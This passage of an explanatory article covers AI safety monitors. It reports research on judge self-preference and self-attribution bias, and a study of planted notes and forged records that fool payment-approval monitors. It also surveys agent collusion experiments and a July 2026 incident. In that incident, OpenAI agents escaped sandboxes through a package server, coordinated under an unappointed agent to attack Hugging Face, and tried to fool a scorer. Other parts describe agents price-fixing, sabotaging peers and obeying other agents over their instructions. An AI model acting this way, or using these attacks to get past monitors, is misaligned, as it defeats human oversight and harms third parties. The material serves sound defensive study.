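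On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65% probability of being the better choice, compared with 42% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 23-point difference counts as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, about 10% of the bias that earlier methods would have reported remained after this correction, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias. Most of the models tested were from 2024 or earlier.

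This is reassuring about favouritism but less so about monitoring, because a judge that finds a question too hard can still pick the wrong answer. The cause of the error matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since hiding the author's identity will not help a judge that cannot tell which answer is right.

Familiar wording may explain part of the preference that remains. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from four model families all favored their own family's answers. The effect shrank by 61% after the analysis controlled for the probability each judge assigned to the text. The judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

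### The same action in a fresh conversation

How a developer presents an action to the monitor can matter more than who produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and tool actions for correctness or risk. They presented each action in up to three ways:

- In a fresh conversation, the action appeared in the user's message.
- In a follow-up question, the action appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
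- In a single reply, the model both produced the action and rated it.

The researchers measured how well the model's ratings of its own patches separated working ones from broken ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. It was 0.99 when the model rated patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in answer to a follow-up question and 0.89 in a single reply. The bias mostly raised the ratings of broken patches.

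In another test, comments hidden in a code repository led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Large shifts towards caution were five to ten times less common than large shifts away from it.

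Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias came from the structure of the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. When a model rated another model's code, the bias often disappeared. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' actions could therefore overestimate how well the monitor will judge its own actions.

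The easiest remedy is to review each action in a new conversation. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), this also helps because models perform worse as their input grows. A working session often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while the finished work is typically 5,000 or fewer. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is already separate from the agent's conversation. But a new conversation does not change a model's knowledge, so it does not remove the errors that two copies of a model share.

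More reasoning helps less reliably. It halved conformity to a wrong majority in Soffer and colleagues' tests, but Khullar and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they asked judge models to reason first, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models.

One argument for letting a model monitor itself comes from *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which divides the error of a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning into two parts. The first, the information gap, measures how badly the monitor misreads what the reasoning will lead the agent to do. A monitor that uses the agent's own model has no such gap, and the paper uses this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to hide messages in its reasoning is best monitored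 by itself. The second part is the error in judging whether the resulting action is bad, which using the same model does not remove. A copy of the model may understand the hidden plan perfectly and still approve it, especially if it shares an unwanted goal with the agent.

### From exam questions to agents' actions

Most of these studies used fixed questions that nobody had written to fool a particular monitor. A correlation of 0.39 on sentence pairs or 0.28 on factual claims gives a developer reason to doubt that two monitors are independent, but the developer can't use those numbers in the joint-miss formula for payments or file deletions. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's writing, which their experiment did not include.

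Khullar and colleagues' tests were closer to real monitoring because the models judged code changes and tool use. But the tasks were short, and the hidden comments targeted the model while it was writing code, not while it was reviewing it. They also studied how one monitor's rating changed, so their results do not show how often two separate monitors would miss the same action. The closest figure is the φ of 0.09 for Anthropic's testers and its classifier, but the testers were human.

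*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that monitors screening users' requests mostly caught requests the model would have refused anyway and missed many of the harmful ones it would have answered. The model and its monitors treated explicit wording as a sign of harm, so a harmful request in milder language could get past both. Combining two monitors did not solve this problem.

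People may rarely phrase harmful requests mildly, but an attacker who discovers that models share this cue can do so every time. Correlation on ordinary cases therefore may not predict how often models fail together under attack, and this needs a separate test. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) examines the question for monitors that approve payments.

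## Twelve payment monitors and the attacks that fool them together

Luca Zanolini, an independent researcher, attacked AI monitors that approve payments and recorded which of them failed together. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* describes two studies of twelve small monitors and further tests on frontier models. A forged record fooled the monitors that read it and almost no others. A planted note that every monitor read could make many of them, from several model families, block a correct payment, but it hardly ever got one to approve a fraud. Zanolini concluded that an approval rule should count the records behind the approvals instead of the approvals.

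### One payment, three records, twelve verdicts

In the experiment, an AI agent proposes to pay a supplier. The proposal gives the recipient, account, amount, currency and reference, along with a free-text justification. The user's request names the supplier but not the account or the amount, so a monitor has to check those against a record. The three records are the invoice email, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's online portal, and each contains all the details a monitor needs. A payment is good if its recipient, account, amount and reference match the true values, and bad otherwise.

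Zanolini used four small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model served as three separate monitors, one for each record, making twelve in total. Every monitor read the request, the proposed payment and the justification, but only its own record. It could approve or reject the payment, and an unreadable answer counted as a rejection.

An attacker could add text to the justification, which all twelve monitors read, or change a record, which only four of them read. The attacker could replace a record's account number or amount, or plant a note in it. Another small model, OLMo 3 7B, wrote many of the justification notes by repeatedly rewriting a draft and keeping the version that fooled its target most often.

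In some attacks, the attacker tried to get a fraudulent payment approved, and in others, to get a good payment blocked. Leaving out the second kind would distort any comparison of approval rules, even though blocking may seem the lesser harm. A rule that requires all twelve monitors to approve looks excellent if it is tested only against the first kind, but an attacker can block a good payment by getting just one monitor to reject it.

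The models answer with some randomness, so Zanolini repeated each attack on 20 payments in one study and 40 in the other. An attack's fooled set is the group of monitors that gave the wrong verdict at least half the time.

### Safe rules, live rules and lists of joint failures

An approval rule is safe if it never allows a bad payment and live if it allows every good one. Requiring all twelve monitors to approve is safe unless an attack fools every one of them, but a single wrong rejection blocks a good payment. Requiring only one approval blocks a good payment only if all twelve monitors wrongly reject it, but allows a bad payment if an attack fools any of them.

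Finding a better rule requires some assumption about which monitors can fail together. Computer scientists have long faced this problem with services that keep copies of the same data on many servers, and they often assume that no more than a certain number of servers will fail. Malkhi and Reiter, in *Byzantine Quorum Systems*, pointed out that one attacker may compromise servers that are in the same place or run the same software. They replaced this limit with a fail-prone system, a list of the sets of servers that may fail together.

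If one list covers every kind of failure, a safe and live rule exists only when no two sets of monitors on the list together include every monitor. To see why, suppose the monitors form two groups and an attacker can fool either group. On a good payment, the attacker makes group 1 reject, so only group 2 approves. On a bad payment, the attacker makes group 2 approve, while group 1 correctly rejects. The verdicts are the same both times, so any rule must either execute both payments or block both.

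That argument assumes that an attacker can fool the same monitors in both directions. But a model that a false warning can scare into blocking a payment may still be hard to talk into approving a fraud. Zanolini therefore keeps two lists. The fraud list contains each set A of monitors that some attack can make approve a bad payment, and the blocking list contains each set R that some attack can make reject a good one. If M is the set of all monitors, a safe and live rule exists exactly when

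A ∪ R ≠ M for every A on the fraud list and every R on the blocking list.

Zanolini calls this the cross-cover condition. It means that for any fraud attack and any blocking attack, at least one monitor withstands both. Earlier work on replicated services made a similar separation. For example, *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) models servers that attack safety but not liveness. Zanolini credits a 2023 paper with proving that the condition is necessary. The new step was to estimate the two lists by attacking AI monitors.

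### A worked example on the grid

Suppose a forged invoice fools all four monitors that read it, and a note in the justification makes every monitor except the three that run on Gemma reject the payment. The table shows which attack fools each monitor.

| Model | Invoice | Accounting record | Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Both | Note | Note |
| Ministral | Both | Note | Note |
| Qwen | Both | Note | Note |
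| Gemma | Forgery | Neither | Neither |

The cross-cover condition holds for this pair of attacks because two Gemma monitors withstand both. Still, no fixed approval threshold handles both attacks. With the forged invoice, four monitors approve a fraudulent payment, so the threshold must be at least five to block it. With the note, only three monitors approve a legitimate payment, so that threshold would block it too.

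Giving some monitors more votes than others may not help either. Suppose a payment needs votes with a total weight of T, and other notes can spare only Llama, Ministral or Qwen instead of Gemma. Each model's three monitors must then have a combined weight of at least T, because they may be the only ones left to approve a good payment. With four models, the total must be at least 4T. But the four monitors that read the same record must have a combined weight below T, because a forgery can make all of them approve a fraud. With three records, the total must be below 3T, so no set of weights meets both requirements.

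A rule based on the layout of the grid avoids the problem. Under this rule, a payment goes through if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different records between them. The four monitors that approved the forged invoice all read the same record, so the fraud is blocked. The three Gemma monitors that approved the good payment read three different records, so it goes through. If every fraud attack fools only monitors that read one particular record, this is the most permissive rule that is still safe. It also has no weights or thresholds to tune.

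### The pilot's misleading list

Zanolini pre-registered the pilot, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria before querying any model. The pilot tested 54 attacks with each goal and put all 108 sets of fooled monitors on one list. Two of the sets together included all twelve monitors. Under the one-list theory, that meant no rule could be both safe and live, so Zanolini cancelled the planned larger study, as the criteria required.

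The problem seemed to be the list itself, which combined sets of monitors that approved frauds with sets that blocked good payments. The largest approving sets were exactly the three columns of the grid. The largest blocking sets contained eight to ten monitors each, spread across several models and all three records. The two sets that covered the grid were both blocking sets, and an attacker could not use either to get a fraud approved. The combined list treated every monitor that a note could cause to block a good payment as one that the same attacker could also corrupt.

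The cross-cover condition held with separate lists. Every blocking attack left at least two monitors approving, and together those monitors always read at least two records.

Zanolini noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so the pattern needed a fresh test. The pilot's fraud attacks had also been weak. In 302 of the 310 rewriting rounds, the note produced no wrong approvals, so OLMo had almost nothing to build on. Zanolini wrote a second protocol that predicted the new pattern, froze it, and ran a confirmation study with new payments and new attacks.

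### Frauds stayed with one record, but false warnings spread

The confirmation study used 84 attacks and collected 111,752 verdicts. Its fraud attacker was stronger because it had about twice as many rounds to improve each note and, for three of the four models, could see the probability of approval, so it could detect progress before a verdict changed. In some notes, it also argued from the details of the payment instead of simply giving an order.

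The fraud list again consisted of the three columns. In 99.9% of 3,120 fraud attempts, all the monitors that wrongly approved had read the same record. No note in the justification reliably made any model approve a fraud, and the most successful one worked on 8.3% of the payments used to develop it. Notes planted in a record were more persuasive, but only the monitors that read that record could see them. In the pilot, a false notice that the supplier's account had changed made the Llama, Qwen and Gemma readers approve 33% to 48% of frauds, while the Ministral reader approved 1%.

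Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, since a monitor that never sees the invoice cannot be fooled by a forged one. The more informative finding is that text read by all twelve monitors failed to persuade them into fraud. If it had succeeded, the sets of fooled monitors would have spanned columns, and the two-record rule would have been unsafe.

Notes that tried to block good payments were much more successful. Zanolini aimed 38 of them at one or two model families each. All 38 made Ministral reject at least half of the good payments, while 17 did this to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma. The intended target made little difference. In the pilot, one note written for Gemma fooled Gemma's monitors on 25% of payments, Qwen's on 93% and Ministral's on all of them.

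Almost all of this influence came through the justification. When Zanolini hid that field from a copy of the twelve monitors, no note raised any model's rejection rate more than five percentage points above its usual level. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's messages from the classifier in Claude Code. Hiding the field removed the text meant to persuade the models, so the result does not mean that they became harder to persuade.

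### A shared record predicts joint failure

A developer would like to know which monitors will fail together without having to attack them first. For each of the 66 pairs, Zanolini calculated φ, the correlation between the two monitors' errors under attack, then tested how well other facts about the pairs predicted their ranking by φ. In the table, 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no relationship.

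| Predictor | Pilot | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The two monitors read the same record | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| They run on the same model | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| They make errors together without an attack | 0.14 | −0.11 |

Reading the same record strongly predicted that two monitors would fail together, but running on the same model barely did. Zanolini had expected the model to matter more for blocking attacks, but it was a weak predictor there too, at 0.17. Ministral and Qwen come from different developers, yet they often failed together because both tended to obey planted notes.

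The weak correlation between the monitors' ordinary errors is harder to interpret, because they made so few. In the pilot, no monitor approved any of 20 frauds that came without a persuasive note or forged record, and each rejected at most three of 20 good payments. The correlation is therefore mostly noise, and a pool of less accurate monitors might show a stronger one.

### Comparing the approval rules

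To compare rules fairly, Zanolini tuned each type of rule on half of the attacks, looking for versions that approved no more than 1% of frauds, and tested them on the other half. The good payments in the test included some with a blocking attack and some without.

| Rule | Frauds approved | Good payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 9.9% | 81.2% |
| All twelve approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |
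| At least seven approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| At least five approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Best weighted vote | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Approvals from at least two records | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The best weighted vote gives more influence to monitors that were more accurate during tuning. The two-record rule was just as safe but blocked only about an eighth as many good payments, a difference of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 9.8). Zanolini had predicted a difference of at least five points. When the tuning data left out all the notes written for one model family, the difference shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, with three of the four results below five.

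The simple counts do badly because a forged record can get a fraudulent payment four approvals, so the threshold has to be five. A note that causes eight of the twelve monitors to withhold approval is then enough to block a legitimate payment. The two-record rule can accept as few as two approvals because it also depends on where they came from.

Accepting two approvals lets a fraud through if a forgery fools the readers of one record and a monitor elsewhere makes an unrelated mistake. This happened in about 0.1% of the fraud attempts. A stricter version of the rule, which tolerates one such mistake, approved no frauds but blocked 13.2% of good payments.

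Zanolini also simulated an attacker who knew the rule and could choose the most effective of the 84 attacks. That attacker blocked 10% of good payments under the two-record rule, 60% under the weighted vote and 100% under a simple majority. None of the three rules approved a fraud. In a separate test, OLMo wrote new notes intended to change the final decision of the two-record rule or the weighted vote, but none did. Its best notes changed up to 38% of the individual verdicts. Because they never changed a final decision on the practice payments, OLMo had little to guide its rewriting, so its failure is only weak evidence that the rules would withstand a better attacker.

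*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) reached a similar rule through theory and simulation. It counts how many separate faults are needed to affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of them rely on the same outdated data feed, one fault is enough. The paper proves that adding reviewers cannot increase this number unless the approval threshold also rises, because the original three can still approve the action by themselves.

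### One note breaks the condition

The two-record rule did well on average, but Zanolini had also pre-registered a worst-case test that required the cross-cover condition to hold for every attack in the confirmation study. The condition failed on a single note, which OLMo had written to make Gemma block payments, using arguments based on the payment's own details. The table shows how often each monitor rejected a good payment that came with this note.

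| Model | Invoice | Accounting record | Portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 98–100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Ministral | 50–65% | 50–65% | 50–65% |
| Qwen | 40% | 58–65% | 58–65% |
| Gemma | 0% | 58–65% | 58–65% |

Ten of the twelve monitors rejected at least half of the payments. The other two, Qwen and Gemma with the invoice, read the same record. If only those two approve a payment, it may be good and the note may have misled the other ten, or it may be a fraud with a forged invoice. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so no rule based on these twelve monitors' verdicts is both safe and live against every attack in the study.

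Under the two-record rule, even the attacker with a choice of 84 attacks blocked only 10% of good payments. This was because six of the monitors that read another record rejected only 50% to 65% of the time, and one approval from any of them was enough to let a payment through when an invoice reader had also approved. But a slightly more persuasive note could remove those approvals. Six other notes, which OLMo had written against two model families at once to break the condition, all failed, so a developer could have run a reasonable set of tests and missed the attack that worked.

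Zanolini had decided in advance, in a frozen protocol, that with this outcome the empirical part of the paper "becomes the negative result". The paper presents it that way for the pool of twelve monitors.

### Adding a monitor that no note can persuade

The protocol also included a second pool with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, which is an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the accounting record. It does not read the justification, so no note can change its verdict. When the note written for Gemma left only two invoice readers approving, the engine approved as well. The approvals then came from two records, and the payment went through.

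With the engine included, the cross-cover condition held for every attack in the study and in all 1,000 random resamples of the data that Zanolini used to test the result's stability. The two-record rule blocked 0.6% of good payments in this pool, compared with 5.8% for the best weighted vote. In a simple majority vote, the engine would have had one of thirteen votes, and the monitors fooled by the note could have outvoted it.

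A forged accounting record can still fool the engine. Suppose a system has only three monitors: an engine for the accounting record and language models for the invoice and the portal. A note that persuades both models to reject a good payment leaves the engine as its only approver. A forged accounting record can make the engine the only approver of a fraud. Only the engine approves in both cases, so the cross-cover condition fails again. The condition holds with two engines and one model, because after any single forgery or note, monitors for two different records still give the right answer.

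Some attackers may be able to persuade every language model and also forge records for the same payment. If such an attacker can forge b records, the system needs 2b + 1 engines, each with its own independent record. One forgery, for example, requires three engines. The attacker could use the b forgeries to get b approvals for a fraudulent payment, so a safe rule must require at least b + 1 approvals. The attacker could also use them to make b engines reject a good payment, so b + 1 other engines must remain to approve it.

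Zanolini concedes that three rule engines could do this task without language models if all three records had neatly structured fields. But an invoice email is ordinary text, so even finding the amount requires some reading. A rule engine also cannot judge whether a contract clause is acceptable or notice that a payment matching every record is a duplicate.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary code adds more to a language model than a second language model does. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that without an adaptive attacker, fixed rules plus one model judge worked almost like two independent layers, while two model judges worked like 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers.

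### Frontier models resisted notes but believed forgeries

The twelve monitors ran on models small enough for a personal computer, so Zanolini replayed a sample of the pilot's attacks on larger models, without pre-registering these tests. The table shows how often notes in the justification made each model block a good payment.

| Model | Good payments blocked by notes |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 87% |
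| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% |

Size alone does not explain the ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than the four small models but followed the notes more often than three of them, and Gemma was the smallest of all. None of the models in the table approved a fraud because of a note in the justification. But DeepSeek approved 42% of frauds when the record it read contained a false notice of an account change, while Opus, Astra and Argon approved none of them. The only note that changed a verdict from any of these three was a false security notice in the supplier's portal, which made Argon block one good payment.

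Forged records fooled the frontier models as easily as the small ones. Opus and Astra gave a wrong verdict when, and only when, the record they read contained a substituted account or amount. They made the same mistakes when they read the same record, so the second model caught nothing the first had missed. Each monitor's verdict was reasonable, because nothing it could see contradicted the forgery. Giving the monitors a second record would solve this problem, whereas a better model reading the same record would still be fooled.

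Notes did not affect the Opus or Astra monitors, so the two-record rule had no advantage over a well-chosen vote count for them. In a pool of these six monitors, neither kind of rule made any errors on the test attacks. No rule worked well with only the three DeepSeek monitors, because one note could fool all of them. The best rules that approved no frauds still blocked about 35% of good payments. Counting records helps most when notes can fool some of the monitors but not all.

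The replayed attacks were written for the small models, so they are a mild test of the frontier ones. Zanolini also had other models write attacks for Opus, for about $76. None of DeepSeek's 640 attempts on new payments succeeded. On one target, Opus's own estimate of how likely it was to give the wrong verdict rose from 34% to 84%, but its verdicts did not change. Zanolini did not tailor attacks to Astra or Argon.

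A model that resists planted instructions in one test may follow them in another. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) had models read payment details from five documents, one of which contained a planted instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the instruction every time, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had ignored every planted note in Zanolini's replay. This may be because Zanolini's monitors had a specific payment to check field by field and a warning to treat the evidence as data, while Pandey and colleagues asked the models to extract the details themselves.

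The defence that Pandey and colleagues tested also counts independent sources. The model reads each document separately, and ordinary code accepts a value only if enough of the documents support it. When one of five documents was corrupted, the defended system executed no fraudulent payments, even with models that followed the instruction every time.

### When Opus is too suspicious

Zanolini found another way to block payments by accident. A small model assigned to write an attack on Opus refused, and its refusal went into the invoice email in place of the attack. Opus then rejected 11 of 40 correct payments.

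In a follow-up test, Zanolini added different lines to the invoice emails for 40 correct payments. Opus rejected 30% of payments when the line was the stray refusal, 7% when it was a mild notice that a security filter had flagged the message, and none when it was a polite closing or there was no added line. In every rejection, Opus confirmed that the payment details matched but treated the extra line as a sign of tampering. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek approved all the payments.

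A careful accountant might also hold a payment whose invoice contained such a line. The study counts these rejections as errors because the payments were correct, and an attacker could exploit them to delay a supplier's payment. Only Opus reasoned at length about these payments, so that reasoning may have caused the suspicion.

The two-record rule limits the damage because a suspicious line affects only the monitors that read that record. Suppose a rule engine checks the accounting record, and two models as cautious as Opus check the invoice and the portal. If the invoice and portal both look suspicious and the models reject independently, the two-record rule lets about 91% of good payments through. A rule that required all three approvals would let through 49%.

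### Where a second record is missing

The two-record rule is safe only if no fraud attack fools the readers of more than one record. Apart from rare stray errors, this held in every pool Zanolini tested, because notes in the justification, which all the monitors read, did not persuade them to approve frauds. But that resistance may depend on the prompt. One Llama monitor approved six of 20 plain frauds under the original prompt, before any attacks. The errors disappeared after Zanolini changed the prompt to require a field-by-field comparison. Zanolini also cites work by the AI safety group Redwood Research in which persuasive text got harmful actions past monitors of coding agents. Where that is possible, one note could persuade the readers of several records to approve a fraud.

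The lists of fooled sets are also incomplete. When Zanolini replayed 18 notes from the pilot on new payments, one fooled a set of monitors that no attack in the confirmation study had fooled together. The two-record rule would have withstood that note, but a developer who estimates such lists from tests should expect attackers to find sets that the tests missed.

The study assumes that the user's request is honest. If a fraudster tricks an employee into requesting a payment to a fake supplier already in the company's records, every monitor can correctly confirm that the payment matches both the request and the records. Preventing that fraud requires a separate check on who may request or authorise payments, such as approval by two people.

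All the payments were fictional, and each had three independent records that contained the right answer. Real facts often have fewer independent sources. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists and found that about three-quarters appeared to be listed by only one authority. A rule that required two sources could not confirm those listings.

Records that look independent may also share an origin. Pandey and colleagues studied 450 packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and looked for evidence of where each package came from. About 16% seemed to have three separate sources of evidence: the npm registry, a signed record of how the package was built, and the code repository. But the build record and the repository both depended on GitHub, so an attacker who took over the repository could forge evidence from both. A rule that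 counted them as two sources would accept a malicious package after a single break-in.

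## Agents acting together: collusion experiments and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Zanolini's payment monitors failed together because they read the same forged record or obeyed the same note, not because they were trying to help each other. Agents can also collude, which means cooperating in a way that the people they work for did not want. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

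### A common aim and a way to coordinate

Collusion, unlike shared error, requires a common aim and a way to coordinate, either by exchanging messages or by predicting what the other agents will do. Suppose a worker proposes to pay the wrong account and a monitor approves the payment. They share an error if both misread the invoice, but they are colluding if the monitor sees that the account is wrong and approves the payment so that the worker can finish its task.

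Tests on ordinary cases can easily miss this. In the earlier example, two monitors with correlated errors both missed the same 3.25% of dangerous payments. If they also agreed to let through one dangerous payment in every thousand, their joint miss rate would rise only to about 3.35%. A developer would probably not notice the increase, even though the monitors would have chosen the extra payments themselves.

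*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem of secret collusion between language models. It focuses on steganography, in which agents hide a message inside harmless-looking text, so a monitor could read everything they write and still miss it. The agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident wrote to each other in abbreviated English, without steganography, on a server meant for software packages.

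Copies of one model are good at predicting each other because they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time, 18 of which named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Such similarity is not collusion, and it can hurt the agents. In another test, agents that shared a job queue all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. But agents with a shared aim could use the same predictability to coordinate without sending each other messages.

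### Price-fixing with and without a private channel

Anthropic tested collusion more directly by having three to eight agents sell goods in a Bertrand game, where sellers compete only on price, which should push prices down towards cost. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

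Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. This result is harder to interpret, because matching a rival's price can also be ordinary competition. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing whether prices stayed well above cost, and the article gives no price levels.

The experiment concerns rival peers, so it is more relevant to a panel of monitors than to an orchestrator, which does not compete with its workers for customers. Cutting the communication channel between monitors may not stop them from coordinating if each can see the others' past verdicts.

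Training can encourage such behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Claude began to lie and form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

### One liar among four scouts

Another Anthropic experiment more closely resembles an orchestrator judging its workers' reports. A Claude agent, the listener, makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot observe. Four scripted scouts each report on part of this world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about facts that affect the decision. Their reports overlap, so a lie eventually contradicts an honest report, but nobody warns the listener that a scout may be unreliable.

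As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better, which suggests that a stronger orchestrator would be harder to fool in this way. But this scout lied alone, and two liars who backed each other up would weaken the simple rule Anthropic used for comparison, which excludes a scout once two others have contradicted it. Xu and colleagues used this kind of collusion in their attack, in which two compromised workers vouched for the same suspicious password reset.

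Making an orchestrator more suspicious can make it worse at using what its workers know. In a separate test, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An orchestrator that discounts any worker who disagrees with the rest would make a group more likely to miss decisive facts that only one worker knows.

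### Three agents and one codebase

Agents running on the same model can have different aims. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to convert a Python program, each into a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

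Each model went through 120 episodes of up to four hours. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after Mythos agents had locked the others out.

Some of the truces were also a mild form of collusion. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers handed over the code. This ended the sabotage, but the losers abandoned their instructions under a deal no person had approved. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In other truces, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a person to step in.

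The agents in this experiment are peers. A single orchestrator would normally assign one language, but the conflict could still arise between two orchestrators working for different users on the same code.

### What OpenAI's agents were told

Each OpenAI agent was supposed to complete its own task alone, so at first the agents were neither peers nor workers. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data, called a flag, from the target program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that each agent was clearly instructed to exploit only one specified flaw and told that any other method would fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research conducted the investigation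 jointly.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

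The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags from public information. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how agents obtained them. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts for this. Most joined the attack on Hugging Face because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked and then fool it.

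### The package server that connected them

Each agent ran in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI let agents install software through Artifactory, a package server that could reach the internet. The server undermined this isolation in two ways. Agents could leave text on it for other agents to find, using only the access they needed to install packages. They also found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet through the server.

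An agent left the first note on 12 May, during training, asking whether anyone had a missing file. By late June, agents had gained administrator access, and on 4 July their activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared password and blocked the flaw it knew about. Less than two days after the new server came online, an agent reached the internet again by another route. Later that day, agents set up a new message board by writing messages as folder names.

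If agents can reach a service that can reach the internet, that service is part of the barrier between the agents and the internet. By Anderson's standard, it should be small enough to analyze completely, and a general-purpose package server is too large for that. The controls that failed were ordinary code, and no agent had to persuade a model to let it out. Deterministic enforcement provided little protection here because the rules left an indirect path open.

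### A coordinator nobody appointed

About 1,200 agents joined the new board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent took over the notes of the board's founder, an agent with the same task but less time left, and began handing out work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

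It had become an orchestrator, although no person had given it authority. Other agents often obeyed it, even when this hurt their own tasks. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their runs but might help the rest. One reasoned, "We should obey collective."

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how an order from another agent could override an agent's judgement. An agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Claude Code's designers worry that a worker could similarly mistake its orchestrator's guess for the user's consent.

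The agents adopted message signing after one of them accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents posted public keys, and the board had 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. A signature could show which agent had sent an order, but the order was still not legitimate because nobody on the board had the authority to approve an attack.

Obedience explains only part of the attack, though. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have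 been easier to recruit than agents doing ordinary work.

OpenAI traces the habit of cooperating to training in which agents delegated work through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found their own channels, and training reinforced this behavior. The Foundation considers this explanation less worrying than the alternative, that models learn to cooperate as a general strategy for hard tasks. Models from outside OpenAI have also cooperated. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

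Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Others objected only to particular tactics. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials, for example, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in.

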